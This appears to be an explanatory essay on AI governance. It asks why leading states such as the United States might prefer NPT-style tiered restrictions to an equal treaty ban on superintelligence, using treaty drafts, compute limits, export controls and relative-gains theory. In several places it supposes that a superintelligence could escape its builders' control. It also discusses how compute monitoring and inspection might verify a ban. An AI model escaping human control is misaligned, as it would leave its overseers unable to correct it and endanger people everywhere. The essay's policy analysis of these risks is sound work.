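# Why leading AI states would prefer tiered restrictions to an equal ban on superintelligence

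## The two kinds of treaty and the nuclear model behind them

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that would greatly exceed human performance in virtually all intellectual work. It would be more capable than artificial general intelligence, which *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes as AI with human-level cognitive abilities. Some researchers believe that a superintelligence would threaten people everywhere, no matter where it was built, and want governments to prevent its development by treaty. Such a treaty could take two broad forms.

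An equal ban would prohibit every party from developing superintelligence, on the same terms. On paper, the United States would give up the same thing as Uruguay. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) presents a draft of this kind from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with a prohibition on large training runs and international monitoring of AI chips. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons already work this way, since even the parties that had these weapons first may not keep them.

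A tiered restriction gives some states rights in AI that it denies to others. The favored states may be named in a treaty, or they may be whichever states developed the technology first. The best-known precedent is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which lets five members keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members. Leading states are those whose companies or laboratories work at or near the frontier of AI, above all the United States, and then China. They have an obvious reason to prefer a tiered restriction to an equal ban, but that does not necessarily mean they would reject an equal ban.

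### Three ways to make a tier

The most explicit kind of tier is a right written into a treaty. An AI version of the NPT might let a handful of states train models above some limit of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model) and forbid all others to do so. Hatz, whose review covers 43 works on the nuclear analogy, also describes looser "club" designs, in which technologically advanced states regulate their own developers, share some of the benefits and withhold chips from states that stay outside. Critics have long objected that such clubs would deepen the division of the world into haves and have-nots, and the nuclear regime faces the same criticism.

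A freeze needs no list of privileged states. Every state stops where it stands on a given day, and the inequality of that day lasts as long as the freeze does. A freeze and an equal ban can use the same words for everybody, but they differ in what a state behind the frontier may still do. If the treaty sets one common ceiling a little above the best existing model, China and France may climb to it, and the American lead in models shrinks with time. If each state must stay at its own present level, the leader keeps its better models and nobody may catch up. A ban on superintelligence is compatible with either rule for weaker models, so two treaties with the same ban could treat the leader's advantage quite differently. Scher raises the related difficulty that a halt to training does little about dangerous models that someone has already trained, and in that case the treaty would have to draw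 its line somewhere else.

Export controls create tiers without a treaty. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that restricts sales of AI chips to third-party data centers in countries under arms embargo and requires licenses for five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The five are Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The rule's real target is China. A Chinese company that cannot legally buy a cutting-edge Nvidia processor could still rent time on one abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes.

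The United States has also restricted AI models. In June 2026 Anthropic took its newest systems, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with a government directive against their use by foreign nationals (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls less than three weeks later (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, 2026). Tiers therefore already exist without a treaty. The states on the lower tier had agreed to nothing and got nothing in exchange, and the United States could tighten or loosen the rule alone.

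### How the NPT divides its members

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, whose text the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs publishes, opened for signature on July 1, 1968 and has been in force since 1970. Article IX creates two classes of member by defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Because that date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature, no other country can qualify, even if it builds nuclear weapons.

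The two classes have different duties. Under Article I, the five undertake not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone, and not to help or encourage any other state to get them. The article does not restrict the weapons they already own. Under Article II, the remaining members undertake not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons. Article III requires only these members to accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), each state declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors check the declarations through on-site measurement and surveillance. Secret facilities are harder to find, so inspectors rely heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies.

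The NPT offers the non-nuclear states three things in return. Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" of all parties to peaceful nuclear energy and commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for it. Article V promises cheap access to the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, an offer that is now outdated. In Article VI every party, including the five nuclear-weapon states, promises to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The arms race is to end "at an early date", but Article VI sets no date for disarmament and requires the parties only to negotiate. It still matters for the comparison with AI, because it adds a promise of eventual equality to a tiered treaty.

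Each of the five can also block any amendment that would change its own status. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party then on the IAEA's Board of Governors. Article X lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. It also left a conference to decide the treaty's duration after 25 years, and in 1995 the members chose to continue it indefinitely with its tiers intact. By Baker's count, only ten states now have no treaty commitment against acquiring nuclear weapons: the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states and five states outside every non-proliferation treaty.

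The nuclear model fits AI imperfectly. The exchange in Articles II to IV assumes that a state can have nuclear reactors without nuclear weapons, and that inspectors can tell the difference. Scher doubts that AI divides as cleanly, since a more powerful system is directly more dangerous. A leading state that offered others "peaceful AI" in return for their consent would have to decide which capabilities count as peaceful, and might give away much of what it hoped to keep. Another difference is that private companies build most AI, whereas governments own nuclear weapons. Hatz accepts that such differences exist but still defends the comparison, arguing that it is useful to learn why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

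### Who leads in late 2026, and by how much

The United States leads and China comes second. The size of the gap depends on what one measures.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, took to match the scores of publicly available closed models on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the top closed model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points. The top open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, so the lag was about three months.

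The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the October newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores about where the best closed models did six to seven months earlier, though they note that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a lag of four to seven months for slightly older models on the institute's own cyber evaluations, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. For general capability, Epoch AI's topic page *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months over the first part of 2026.

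All of these figures compare open models with closed ones, which is a poor proxy for comparing China with the United States. Amazon's Ergo is an open American model, and it is 177 days behind, about three months further back than Kimi. Raschka notes that laboratories may also have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A government assessing its lead would care about those models at least as much as about the ones on sale.

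It is also unclear how well a Chinese score measures what China could do alone. Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* in July 2026, put China six to eight months behind and argued that it was relying increasingly on American technology to stay even that close. The White House has accused Moonshot AI of training its Kimi K3 model on banned American chips in Thailand and on data from "distillation," the practice of querying a rival's model on a huge scale and training on the answers. If the accusation is right, China's position depends partly on access that Washington is trying to cut off.

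The gap in hardware is far larger. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in the November *Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. A treaty could take away a three-month lead in models and leave a seven-to-one lead in chips, or the reverse.

### The argument for tiers

The case that a leading state would prefer tiers to an equal ban comes down to four premises.

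1. A lead in AI is valuable to the state that holds it.
2. An equal ban removes more of that lead than tiers do.
3. States weigh relative position. They care how much they gain compared with a rival, as well as how much they gain.
4. The state with the better outside option, meaning better prospects if there is no agreement, shapes the deal.

Premises 1 and 2 give the leader's motive for preferring tiered restrictions. Premise 3 addresses the objection that an equal ban might make everyone safer, including the leader. Even if it did, an American government that watches the gap with China will see the ban as a disadvantage if it also narrows that gap. Premise 4 links what the leader wants to what it can get.

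None of the four premises is secure as it stands. Premise 2 depends on how the treaty is drafted, as the difference between a common ceiling and a freeze shows. Premise 1 looks much weaker if a superintelligence would escape its builder's control.

Even if all four hold, they show only that a leading state would prefer tiered restrictions to an equal ban, not that it would refuse the ban if no other treaty were on offer. Let T be the value of tiered restrictions to the state, B the value of an equal ban, and N the value it expects with no agreement. The state prefers tiers if T is greater than B, but it refuses the ban only if N is greater than B. Suppose T is 8 and B is 5. If N is 2, the state would rather have tiers but will sign the ban if the alternative is no treaty. If N is 6, it will refuse the ban but would still accept tiers. If N is 9, it will refuse both.

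The first three premises bear mainly on T and B and don't determine N, but whether a state would refuse the ban depends on N. Premise 4 does concern N, though it leaves open how high N is. Outsiders also can't easily tell a real refusal from a bargaining position, because a state that would eventually accept the ban has every reason to deny it while tiers still seem within reach. For the United States, the export controls it already runs and can adjust on its own raise N, while the chance that someone, possibly an American company, builds a superintelligence that nobody can control lowers it.

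## What each proposal would take from a leading state

Premise 2 was that an equal ban removes more of a leader's advantage than tiers do. No treaty of either kind exists for superintelligence, so the premise can be tested only against proposals by researchers and campaigners. These vary widely in what they would take from the United States. Some of the bans would leave American companies most of what they have now, and one tiered proposal would open American data centers to auditors.

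### Proposals for an equal ban

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most detailed ban. Article I forbids every party to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to let anyone within its borders do so. The parties also promise to avoid activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence, and to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop states that haven't joined.

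The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably tell in advance whether a training run will produce such a system, so the practical limits apply to training compute:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must first show its code and data to the agreement's technical body. Inspectors from the United States and China, present at the site, must then approve the run in writing.
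- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.

Models that predate the agreement may stay in use, but no further training run on them may exceed 10²³ FLOP. The technical body can grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

Within 120 days, each party must also move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, into declared and monitored facilities. A cluster of that size needs about a week to perform 10²² operations, so a developer who stayed under the chip limit to avoid inspectors would need nearly two years to reach the 10²⁴ operations of a forbidden model.

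According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, chip factories must also accept monitoring or close. States must restrict research into more efficient chips, into training spread across many sites, and into methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. Leaving is also harder than under the NPT. A state must give twelve months' notice instead of three, and during that year the others may act to ensure that it doesn't retain the capacity to pursue superintelligence.

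Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They also list the risk of leaking sensitive information and the cost to industry and financial markets. They accept these drawbacks because they consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous.

The draft bans superintelligence for every party but does not give them equal control over the agreement. The United States and China are the initial members of the Executive Council that governs it, and each can veto the technical body's decisions. A French laboratory that wanted to train a mid-sized model would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, while France would have no say over a similar run in California. States outside the agreement would be even worse off, because the parties would deny them AI chips and chipmaking equipment. So even this ban has tiers, though none allows a state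 to build superintelligence.

Other proposals for a ban are much less detailed. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed, calls for a prohibition until development has strong public support and there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable. The statement sets no limit on training or chips.

In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026), who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then negotiate an international ban on the principle of "trust but verify". Members would use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against any non-member that tried to build it. Miotti proposes no ceiling for weaker models, so American companies could presumably keep improving theirs up to the threshold for superintelligence,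 which would still have to be defined.

Miotti also claims that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, building superintelligence. If that is right, a leading state gives up nothing of value by renouncing superintelligence, and premise 2 fails for a ban of this kind. But the claim holds only if a superintelligence would escape its builder's control, or at least if governments believe it would.

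### Proposals for tiers

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes keeping dangerous AI away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Governments would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, licensing each sale and inspecting where the chips end up. Companies would protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and build in safeguards against misuse.

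The great powers would keep their own chips and models, and China would count as one of them. Hendrycks and colleagues don't even recommend trying to make American model weights safe from Chinese spies. They think it would take years and drive away the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. They would rather see the superpowers compete in chip production and drones than over who alone has capable AI. (Their separate plan for deterrence by sabotage would discourage either power from racing to superintelligence.)

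One of their rules would bind the leading states themselves. They suggest an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. At present, China might give up more than the United States under this agreement, because China's best models are open and America's are closed.

The second tiered design excludes China, at least at first. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the NPT. Its members would export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips only to states that comply with the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. Stockpiling chips wouldn't protect a state for long, because each generation goes out of date within months or years. The agreement would need only a few active members, since the supply chain runs through the United States,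 Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

Any state could formally qualify, but Belfield expects an agency of US allies without China, because of general hostility between the US and China, fears of espionage and Chinese objections to the existing export controls. China would still have a way to get those controls loosened if it could offer verifiable assurances. Belfield concedes that critics may see the same unfair divide between states as in the NPT.

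Belfield also describes a project in which the United States and its allies would jointly train frontier models on computers in the United States. Washington would make the decisions, have the greatest access to the models and gain the most from them. Allies such as the United Kingdom and France would share the costs in return for limited access and the right to be notified or consulted, much as in the F-35 fighter program. In a later phase, chipmakers might sell their best chips only to the project, which would leave British and French companies unable to train frontier models on their own.

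The United States would give up some freedom under this design too. Unlike the five nuclear powers under the NPT, members of a Secure Chips Agreement would have to track their own chips and follow the agency's standards at home. Belfield suggests that those standards could eventually include data center audits.

### Three separate losses

"Ceding the lead" can mean giving up future superiority, existing models and chips, or freedom from inspection. A treaty can require a state to give up one of these while letting it keep the others almost intact.

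Any ban on superintelligence would take away a state's chance of future superiority, and a leading state would lose more than others under the same rule. Suppose that without a treaty the United States had a 60% chance of building a controllable superintelligence first, and China 20%. A ban would take away both chances, and the United States' is three times as large. The loss may be temporary, though. The Statement on Superintelligence has conditions for lifting the prohibition, and Scher and colleagues want their proposed ban to last until the dangers have receded, potentially for decades. A leader that kept its chips, staff and better models through a short ban would still be ahead when it ended.

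A ban on superintelligence alone would leave existing models and chips in place. A training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take more from a leading state, because it was already below the frontier in 2025. The draft's examples include two open models, China's DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. By comparison, the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*).

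Leading laboratories usually keep their training compute secret, but on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some considerably less (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). The largest models may be exceptions. In a reply to backslashN on LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026), Vladimir Nesov reasons from a hypothetical 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Fable 5. On these numbers, a recent Claude model could use 100 times the draft's limit, and the strongest perhaps 300 times.

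American companies could therefore not train another model like their current ones, though they and everyone else could still run the models they have. The limit would also stop China from training models better than the American ones. The American lead of about three months in general capability, which China might otherwise close, could last for years. That is hard to reconcile with the admission that the agreement cedes the lead. The United States would lose its ability to extend or renew the lead.

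The protection would wear off as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a present-day run of 10²⁶, and old models would lose their advantage. This is one reason they want to restrict research as well as training. If the research limits worked, they would also prolong the leader's advantage.

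More models exist than are publicly listed. Anthropic has three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, according to the Chinese technology site 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The latest scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. A treaty that exempted existing models would also exempt these, unless negotiators decided otherwise.

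A ban might well restrict existing models too, since a halt to training does little about dangerous ones that have already been built. Scher and colleagues would also want controls on the use of any model that could automate much of AI research. Those controls would take from the leader the models it most wanted to keep. Such automation is closer now than when they wrote. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that AI is beginning to do more of the research on algorithms.

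How much a leading state would lose also depends on the unit in which a treaty sets its limit. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors. If so, a common ceiling in FLOP would still let Anthropic build better models than less efficient laboratories. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that laboratories pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this measure doesn't depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning. A treaty that limited only loss would let whoever was best at reinforcement learning pull ahead.

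The institute's draft would put chips under supervision but would not redistribute them. The United States has about seven times China's computing power, so it could still run far more copies of its models. Hendrycks and colleagues expect economic power to depend on both the capability of AI systems and the number of chips available to run them. If they are right, the United States would keep a large part of its advantage even under a strict training limit.

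The United States' greatest loss under the draft would be its freedom from inspection. Nobody could move AI chips, even within one country, without the technical body's approval, which either member of the Executive Council could veto. Read literally, the draft would let Beijing stop an American company from moving chips from Virginia to Texas.

Inspection could also expose how American companies train their models. To limit this, the draft bars inspectors from carrying data out of the facility and requires the technical body to log access to it. But the body would share information about declared runs with both governments. A company could protect its best methods by keeping them out of runs that inspectors would see, but it would then get little benefit from them.

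A narrower ban wouldn't necessarily mean lighter inspection. If all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are illegal, inspectors can prove a violation by showing that a run exceeded the limit. If large runs are legal as long as the result falls short of superintelligence, inspectors have to judge what a model will be able to do, which nobody can yet do confidently before training. Miotti responds to doubts about verification by pointing out that satellites can see large data centers and that a handful of companies control the chip supply. Both points are good, but they help inspectors find the computers and are little help in determining what runs on them.

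Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium largely because, they argue, military planners want the hazardous capabilities and each side would keep developing them, suspecting the other of doing so in secret. This objection is weaker against a treaty that puts inspectors in every large data center, but accepting those inspectors is what would make such a treaty a large sacrifice for the leader.

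More efficient training is a problem for both kinds of treaty. backslashN thinks the Anthropic figures look like very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, since smaller and less visible clusters may become dangerous sooner than expected. Tiers based on chip exports have the same weakness. Belfield accepts that the case for such institutions would be much weaker if better algorithms greatly reduced the need for compute.

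### How each state might rank the designs

The proposals suggest four basic designs. The rankings below are inferences from the proposals' terms, and no government has endorsed these rankings. They are based only on a state's position relative to others, not on the danger that a superintelligence would escape control. Rank 1 is the design a state would like best.

| Design | United States | China | United Kingdom or France |
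|---|---|---|---|
| Allied tier: the United States leads its allies, and China stays outside | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Shared top tier: the United States and China keep frontier AI and restrict others | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Narrow ban: nobody builds superintelligence, but weaker models and chips stay free | 3 | 2 or 3 | 1 |
| Deep ban: the same prohibition, with a low training limit and monitored chips | 4 | 2 or 3 | 3 |

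Under the allied tier, the United States would keep all its existing models and chips and its chance of future superiority, but would have to accept some auditing among allies. This arrangement may not be attainable. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI, and China would have little reason to respect a system designed to keep it behind.

The order of the next two proposals is less certain. A shared top tier would let the United States race ahead, but it would also let China overtake it. A narrow ban would remove the biggest prize but leave the United States its seven-to-one advantage in chips. An American government that expected to win the race would prefer the shared tier, while one that saw its lead shrinking might prefer the narrow ban. Premise 2 is therefore strong for the deep ban, mainly because that ban would bring inspections and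 prevent the leading state from renewing its lead, but it is much weaker for the narrow ban.

China would do best in a shared top tier that let it catch up with the United States. It would have the same rights as the United States and more than any state outside the tier. But membership would be worth less if each member had to stay at its present level, or if Washington kept its chip controls in force. China would then remain behind the United States for as long as the treaty lasted, despite its top-tier rights. Beijing might well prefer an equal ban with a common ceiling.

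China faces a trade-off between the two bans. Under a narrow ban, its companies could keep improving their models up to the limit, though they would probably reach it later than American companies because they have about a seventh of the computing power. A deep ban would keep the gap between Chinese and American models near its present size. It would also stop the United States from using its extra chips for larger training runs and give Beijing the same veto as Washington.

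The allied tier is the worst of the proposals for China, because it would turn export controls that Washington can drop at any time into a standing arrangement among several states. Belfield answers that the current controls already cut China off from advanced chips, and that the agreement would at least give it a way to regain access. That might make the agreement better for China than the controls alone, but it would still be worse than any design that gives China equal rights.

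A smaller frontier state has little hope of building superintelligence first, so it would give up almost nothing under a narrow ban, which would also stop both leading states from building it. The United Kingdom and France would next prefer the allied tier, since it comes with a promise of chips and some access to the best models. That promise may not be reliable. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada gave the Manhattan Project research and scientists, but the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war. The allies could threaten to build a joint project of their own, with Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian talent, and cheap electricity from countries such as France. Belfield regards this as very much their second choice, partly because the East Asian allies depend on American protection.

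A shared top tier is worst for Britain and France if it excludes them. They would not be among the "rogue actors" Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind and could probably still buy chips, but the two superpowers would move further ahead of them.

The deep ban would at least restrain the superpowers, and although its Council is bilateral, it also depends on smaller states. Scher and colleagues estimate that an agreement between the United States and China alone would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next-closest developer caught up. They leave room for more Council members and expect the permanent members of the UN Security Council, including Britain and France, to join only if the terms suit their security and economic interests. If Britain and France each had a Council seat and a veto, they might well prefer the deep ban to limited access to an American project.

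## Relative gains and the value of a lead

Those rankings compare only states' positions relative to one another under each design. But an equal ban might also have large benefits for the United States in itself. The country could stop paying for a race and would face less danger of a war over who wins. If those benefits were large enough, a leading state that considered only its own gain (its absolute gain) would choose the ban and give up its lead. Premise 3 is that states also care about relative gain, meaning how much more or less they gain than a rival.

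### The realist claim

The premise comes from realism, a school of thought in international relations that assumes no authority above states can protect them from one another. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979, quoted in Grieco 1988, *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*) that when insecure states could both gain from cooperating, each has to ask which will gain more. If the gain is split two to one, the state with the larger share may use it to damage or destroy the other. Waltz thought that even if neither state was hostile today, uncertainty about what the other might want later was enough to impede cooperation.

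Grieco used this argument against liberal institutionalists such as Robert Keohane and Robert Axelrod, who saw cheating as the main obstacle to cooperation and thought international institutions could reduce it. Grieco replied that a state may turn down a deal even if everyone would keep it. *Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) quotes the rule that a state will decline or leave an arrangement if it believes its partners are gaining more, even when its own absolute gains are large. Even perfect inspection might therefore not persuade the leading state to sign a treaty on superintelligence.

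Grieco also put the idea into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own payoff, W is the rival's, and U is the value the state places on the outcome after accounting for the gap between the two payoffs. The coefficient k measures how sensitive the state is to that gap. At k = 0, the state cares only about its own payoff. At k = 1, it would give up one unit of its own payoff to stop the gap from moving one unit against it.

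Grieco compared k to a coefficient in Lewis Richardson's model of arms races, which measures how strongly one state feels it must match another's weapons. k depends on the rival. It is low between countries that do not expect to fight each other, such as the United States and Canada, though Grieco thought it was above zero even between allies. The United States could therefore worry a great deal about China catching up in AI and hardly at all about Britain doing so.

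### A worked example

The payoffs below are invented for illustration, and they leave out any catastrophe that would strike both states. Each state gets its highest payoff under the ban, which saves the costs of racing and reduces the danger of war. Tiered restrictions save some of those costs and leave the leader's advantage intact.

| Outcome | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Leader's U | Follower's U |
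|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 5 | 1 | 5 + 4k | 1 − 4k |
| Tiers | 7 | 3 | 7 + 4k | 3 − 4k |
| Equal ban | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The leader's choice depends on k:

- Below 0.25, it prefers the ban to tiers.
- Between 0.25 and 0.75, it prefers tiers but would accept the ban if the alternative were no treaty.
- Above 0.75, it refuses the ban.

Each threshold is the leader's absolute gain from the ban divided by the lead it would lose. Compared with no treaty, the ban gives the leader 3 more units but removes its lead of 4, so the threshold is 3/4, or 0.75. Compared with tiers, the ban gives 1 more unit and removes the same lead, so the threshold is 0.25. A higher k makes both no treaty and tiers more valuable to the leader, while the value of the ban stays at 8. A leader with k above 0.25 therefore prefers tiers to the ban, and one with k above 0.75 would refuse the ban even if the alternative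 were no treaty.

The follower ranks the ban first at any k, since the ban raises its own payoff and closes the gap. It also prefers tiers to no treaty by 2 units, but only because these tiers leave the gap at 4. If tiers instead gave the leader 9 and the follower 3, the gap would grow to 6, and a follower with k above 1 would prefer no treaty. If superintelligence makes Washington very sensitive to the gap, it probably does the same to Beijing, which may therefore reject tiers that widen the American lead.

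The ban in the example erases the lead completely, which makes it harsher than most actual proposals. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would leave the United States its advantage in chips. If the ban were worth 8 to the leader and 6 to the follower, both thresholds would double, to 0.5 and 1.5. A leader with k = 1 would refuse a ban that erased its lead but accept this one.

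The absolute payoffs matter just as much. If the ban gave both states a payoff of 6 instead of 8, the leader would prefer tiers even at k = 0, and explaining that preference would not require premise 3. The leader would refuse the ban altogether at any k above 0.25. Premise 3 therefore matters most to the argument if the ban would make the leader better off in absolute terms, as the ban's supporters believe.

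### Losing a lead is different from falling behind

Grieco's description of realism is narrower than the formula. In a footnote, Grieco says that some states may seek an advantage, but that all of them fear gains that strengthen others. If a state cared only about gaps in its rival's favor, k would not affect the leader's valuations, because the leader in the example is never behind. It would value the ban at 8, tiers at 7 and no treaty at 5, and would choose the ban however fearful it was.

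A leading state that refuses parity must therefore want more than to avoid being behind. It might see the lead itself as protection. In *Reckless States and Realism*, Mearsheimer reads Waltz as saying that states aim to be somewhat more powerful than their potential rivals because this gives them the best chance of survival, though it does not guarantee it. Or the leading state might worry that China, once level, could go on to overtake it. But a ceiling that binds both states addresses this worry better than an open race does, provided that inspectors can enforce it.

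Lieshout also criticizes Grieco's rule that a state refuses whenever its partner gains more, because it leaves out what happens if the state refuses. A state may hate that an ally will profit more from an alliance, Lieshout points out, and still join because the alternative is certain destruction. It may also turn down a deal that favors it over its partner if it is better off without one. The worked example accounts for this by comparing each treaty with having no treaty.

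The formula is also more lenient than the rule. Lieshout imagines a deal that gives one state 25 units and its partner 60. Under the rule, the first state refuses. With k = 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is above zero, so the state accepts. Lieshout counts this as a defect, since Grieco meant k to make cooperation harder. But the formula seems the better guide for judging treaties, because under the rule a leading state would reject a ban that gave it 100 units and its rival 101.

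### Two states or many

In 1991 Duncan Snidal argued that concern for relative gains hinders cooperation between two states, but matters much less as the number of comparable states grows. This is because a deal with one rival also improves a state's position against the rivals left out.

The leader in the example would gain 3 units from the ban, while the follower would gain 7. If they were the only two states, the leader would lose 4 units relative to the follower. Suppose, though, that three other states of similar strength stay outside the deal and gain nothing from it. The leader still loses 4 units relative to its partner, but it gains 3 on each outsider, for a net relative gain of 5 across its four rivals. If it refused, two of the others might make the deal without it and both pull ahead.

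*Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* (Mosher, 2003) argues that Snidal's result depends on two hidden and inaccurate assumptions. The result also applies poorly to a ban on superintelligence. It requires outsiders who miss the benefit, but a ban is supposed to cover everyone, and even a state that didn't sign would benefit from avoiding the race. The leader would give up its lead over every follower at once without gaining on any of them.

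AI is close to a two-state contest for now. The United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power, and no third country has a comparable set of frontier laboratories. Britain and France could matter to an agreement, but Washington has little reason to fear their progress. This could change if the United States and China were the only countries to stop and a third caught up. The two would then share a rival, and each might care less about its gap with the other.

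Lieshout argues that cooperation is easier in a group small enough for its members to notice when one of them fails to do its part. As the only two main parties, the United States and China could watch each other more closely than a hundred states could, even if the gap between them is harder to ignore.

Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less if the states don't start out in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by cheating while the other complies. Whether the example is a prisoner's dilemma depends on a payoff missing from the table, the one for secretly building superintelligence while the rival keeps the ban. If that payoff is above 8 for both states, each has a reason to cheat. If it is lower, perhaps because nobody could control the superintelligence, the leader has much less to fear from equality.

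### Where the sensitivity comes from

Grieco's formula takes k as given. Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) instead uses a game-theoretic model to explain states' concern with relative gains by the constraints they face. States in this model want only to do well for themselves, but they worry about a rival's larger gain because the rival might later use it in a war against them. If war is too damaging to be a realistic option, the worry fades and cooperation becomes possible again. Realism and liberal institutionalism then largely become special cases of one theory, applying in different circumstances.

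Suppose that each unit of advantage would be worth 2 units to the state that held it in a war or serious crisis, and nothing otherwise. Then k is twice the probability of such a conflict. At a 10% probability, k is 0.2 and the leader in the example prefers the ban. At 50%, k is 1 and the leader refuses. The same government could therefore change its answer within a few years without its ultimate goals changing.

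The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) follows Powell in treating the degree of concern about relative gains as an outcome to be explained. This is a useful warning for premise 3, because anyone can explain a refused treaty by saying that k must have been high, or a signed one by saying that it must have been low. The premise predicts something only if k is estimated from evidence other than the treaty's outcome, such as the likelihood of war or the military uses of the technology.

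The post also takes a more radical objection from the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, that states bargaining over something worth fighting for can only make relative gains. They are dividing a fixed amount, so whatever one gains the other loses, and any goodwill that follows is a separate benefit. A treaty on superintelligence would involve both a fixed amount to divide and a separate benefit. America's lead over China is the same thing as China's lag, so no agreement can improve both states' relative positions. But both would save money and face less danger if they didn't race.

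A lead may be valuable even while peace lasts, though Powell's explanation might suggest otherwise. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, Fearon (2018) models two states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Their arms also affect how they settle other disputes, so a state that is ahead may get better terms without fighting. An American lead in AI could therefore be useful in a dispute over trade or Taiwan even if neither side expected war. But racing is also expensive in the model, because arming to deter an attack makes the status quo less attractive to the state that pays for it, which makes peace harder to preserve. The costs that a ban would save come partly from this spiral.

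### How often the concern decides

Liberal institutionalists doubt that concern about relative gains often decides outcomes. According to Grieco, Keohane expected this concern to block cooperation only where states pursue "positional goods" such as status, which a state can enjoy only by ranking above others. Charles Lipson expected it to matter only in security relationships.

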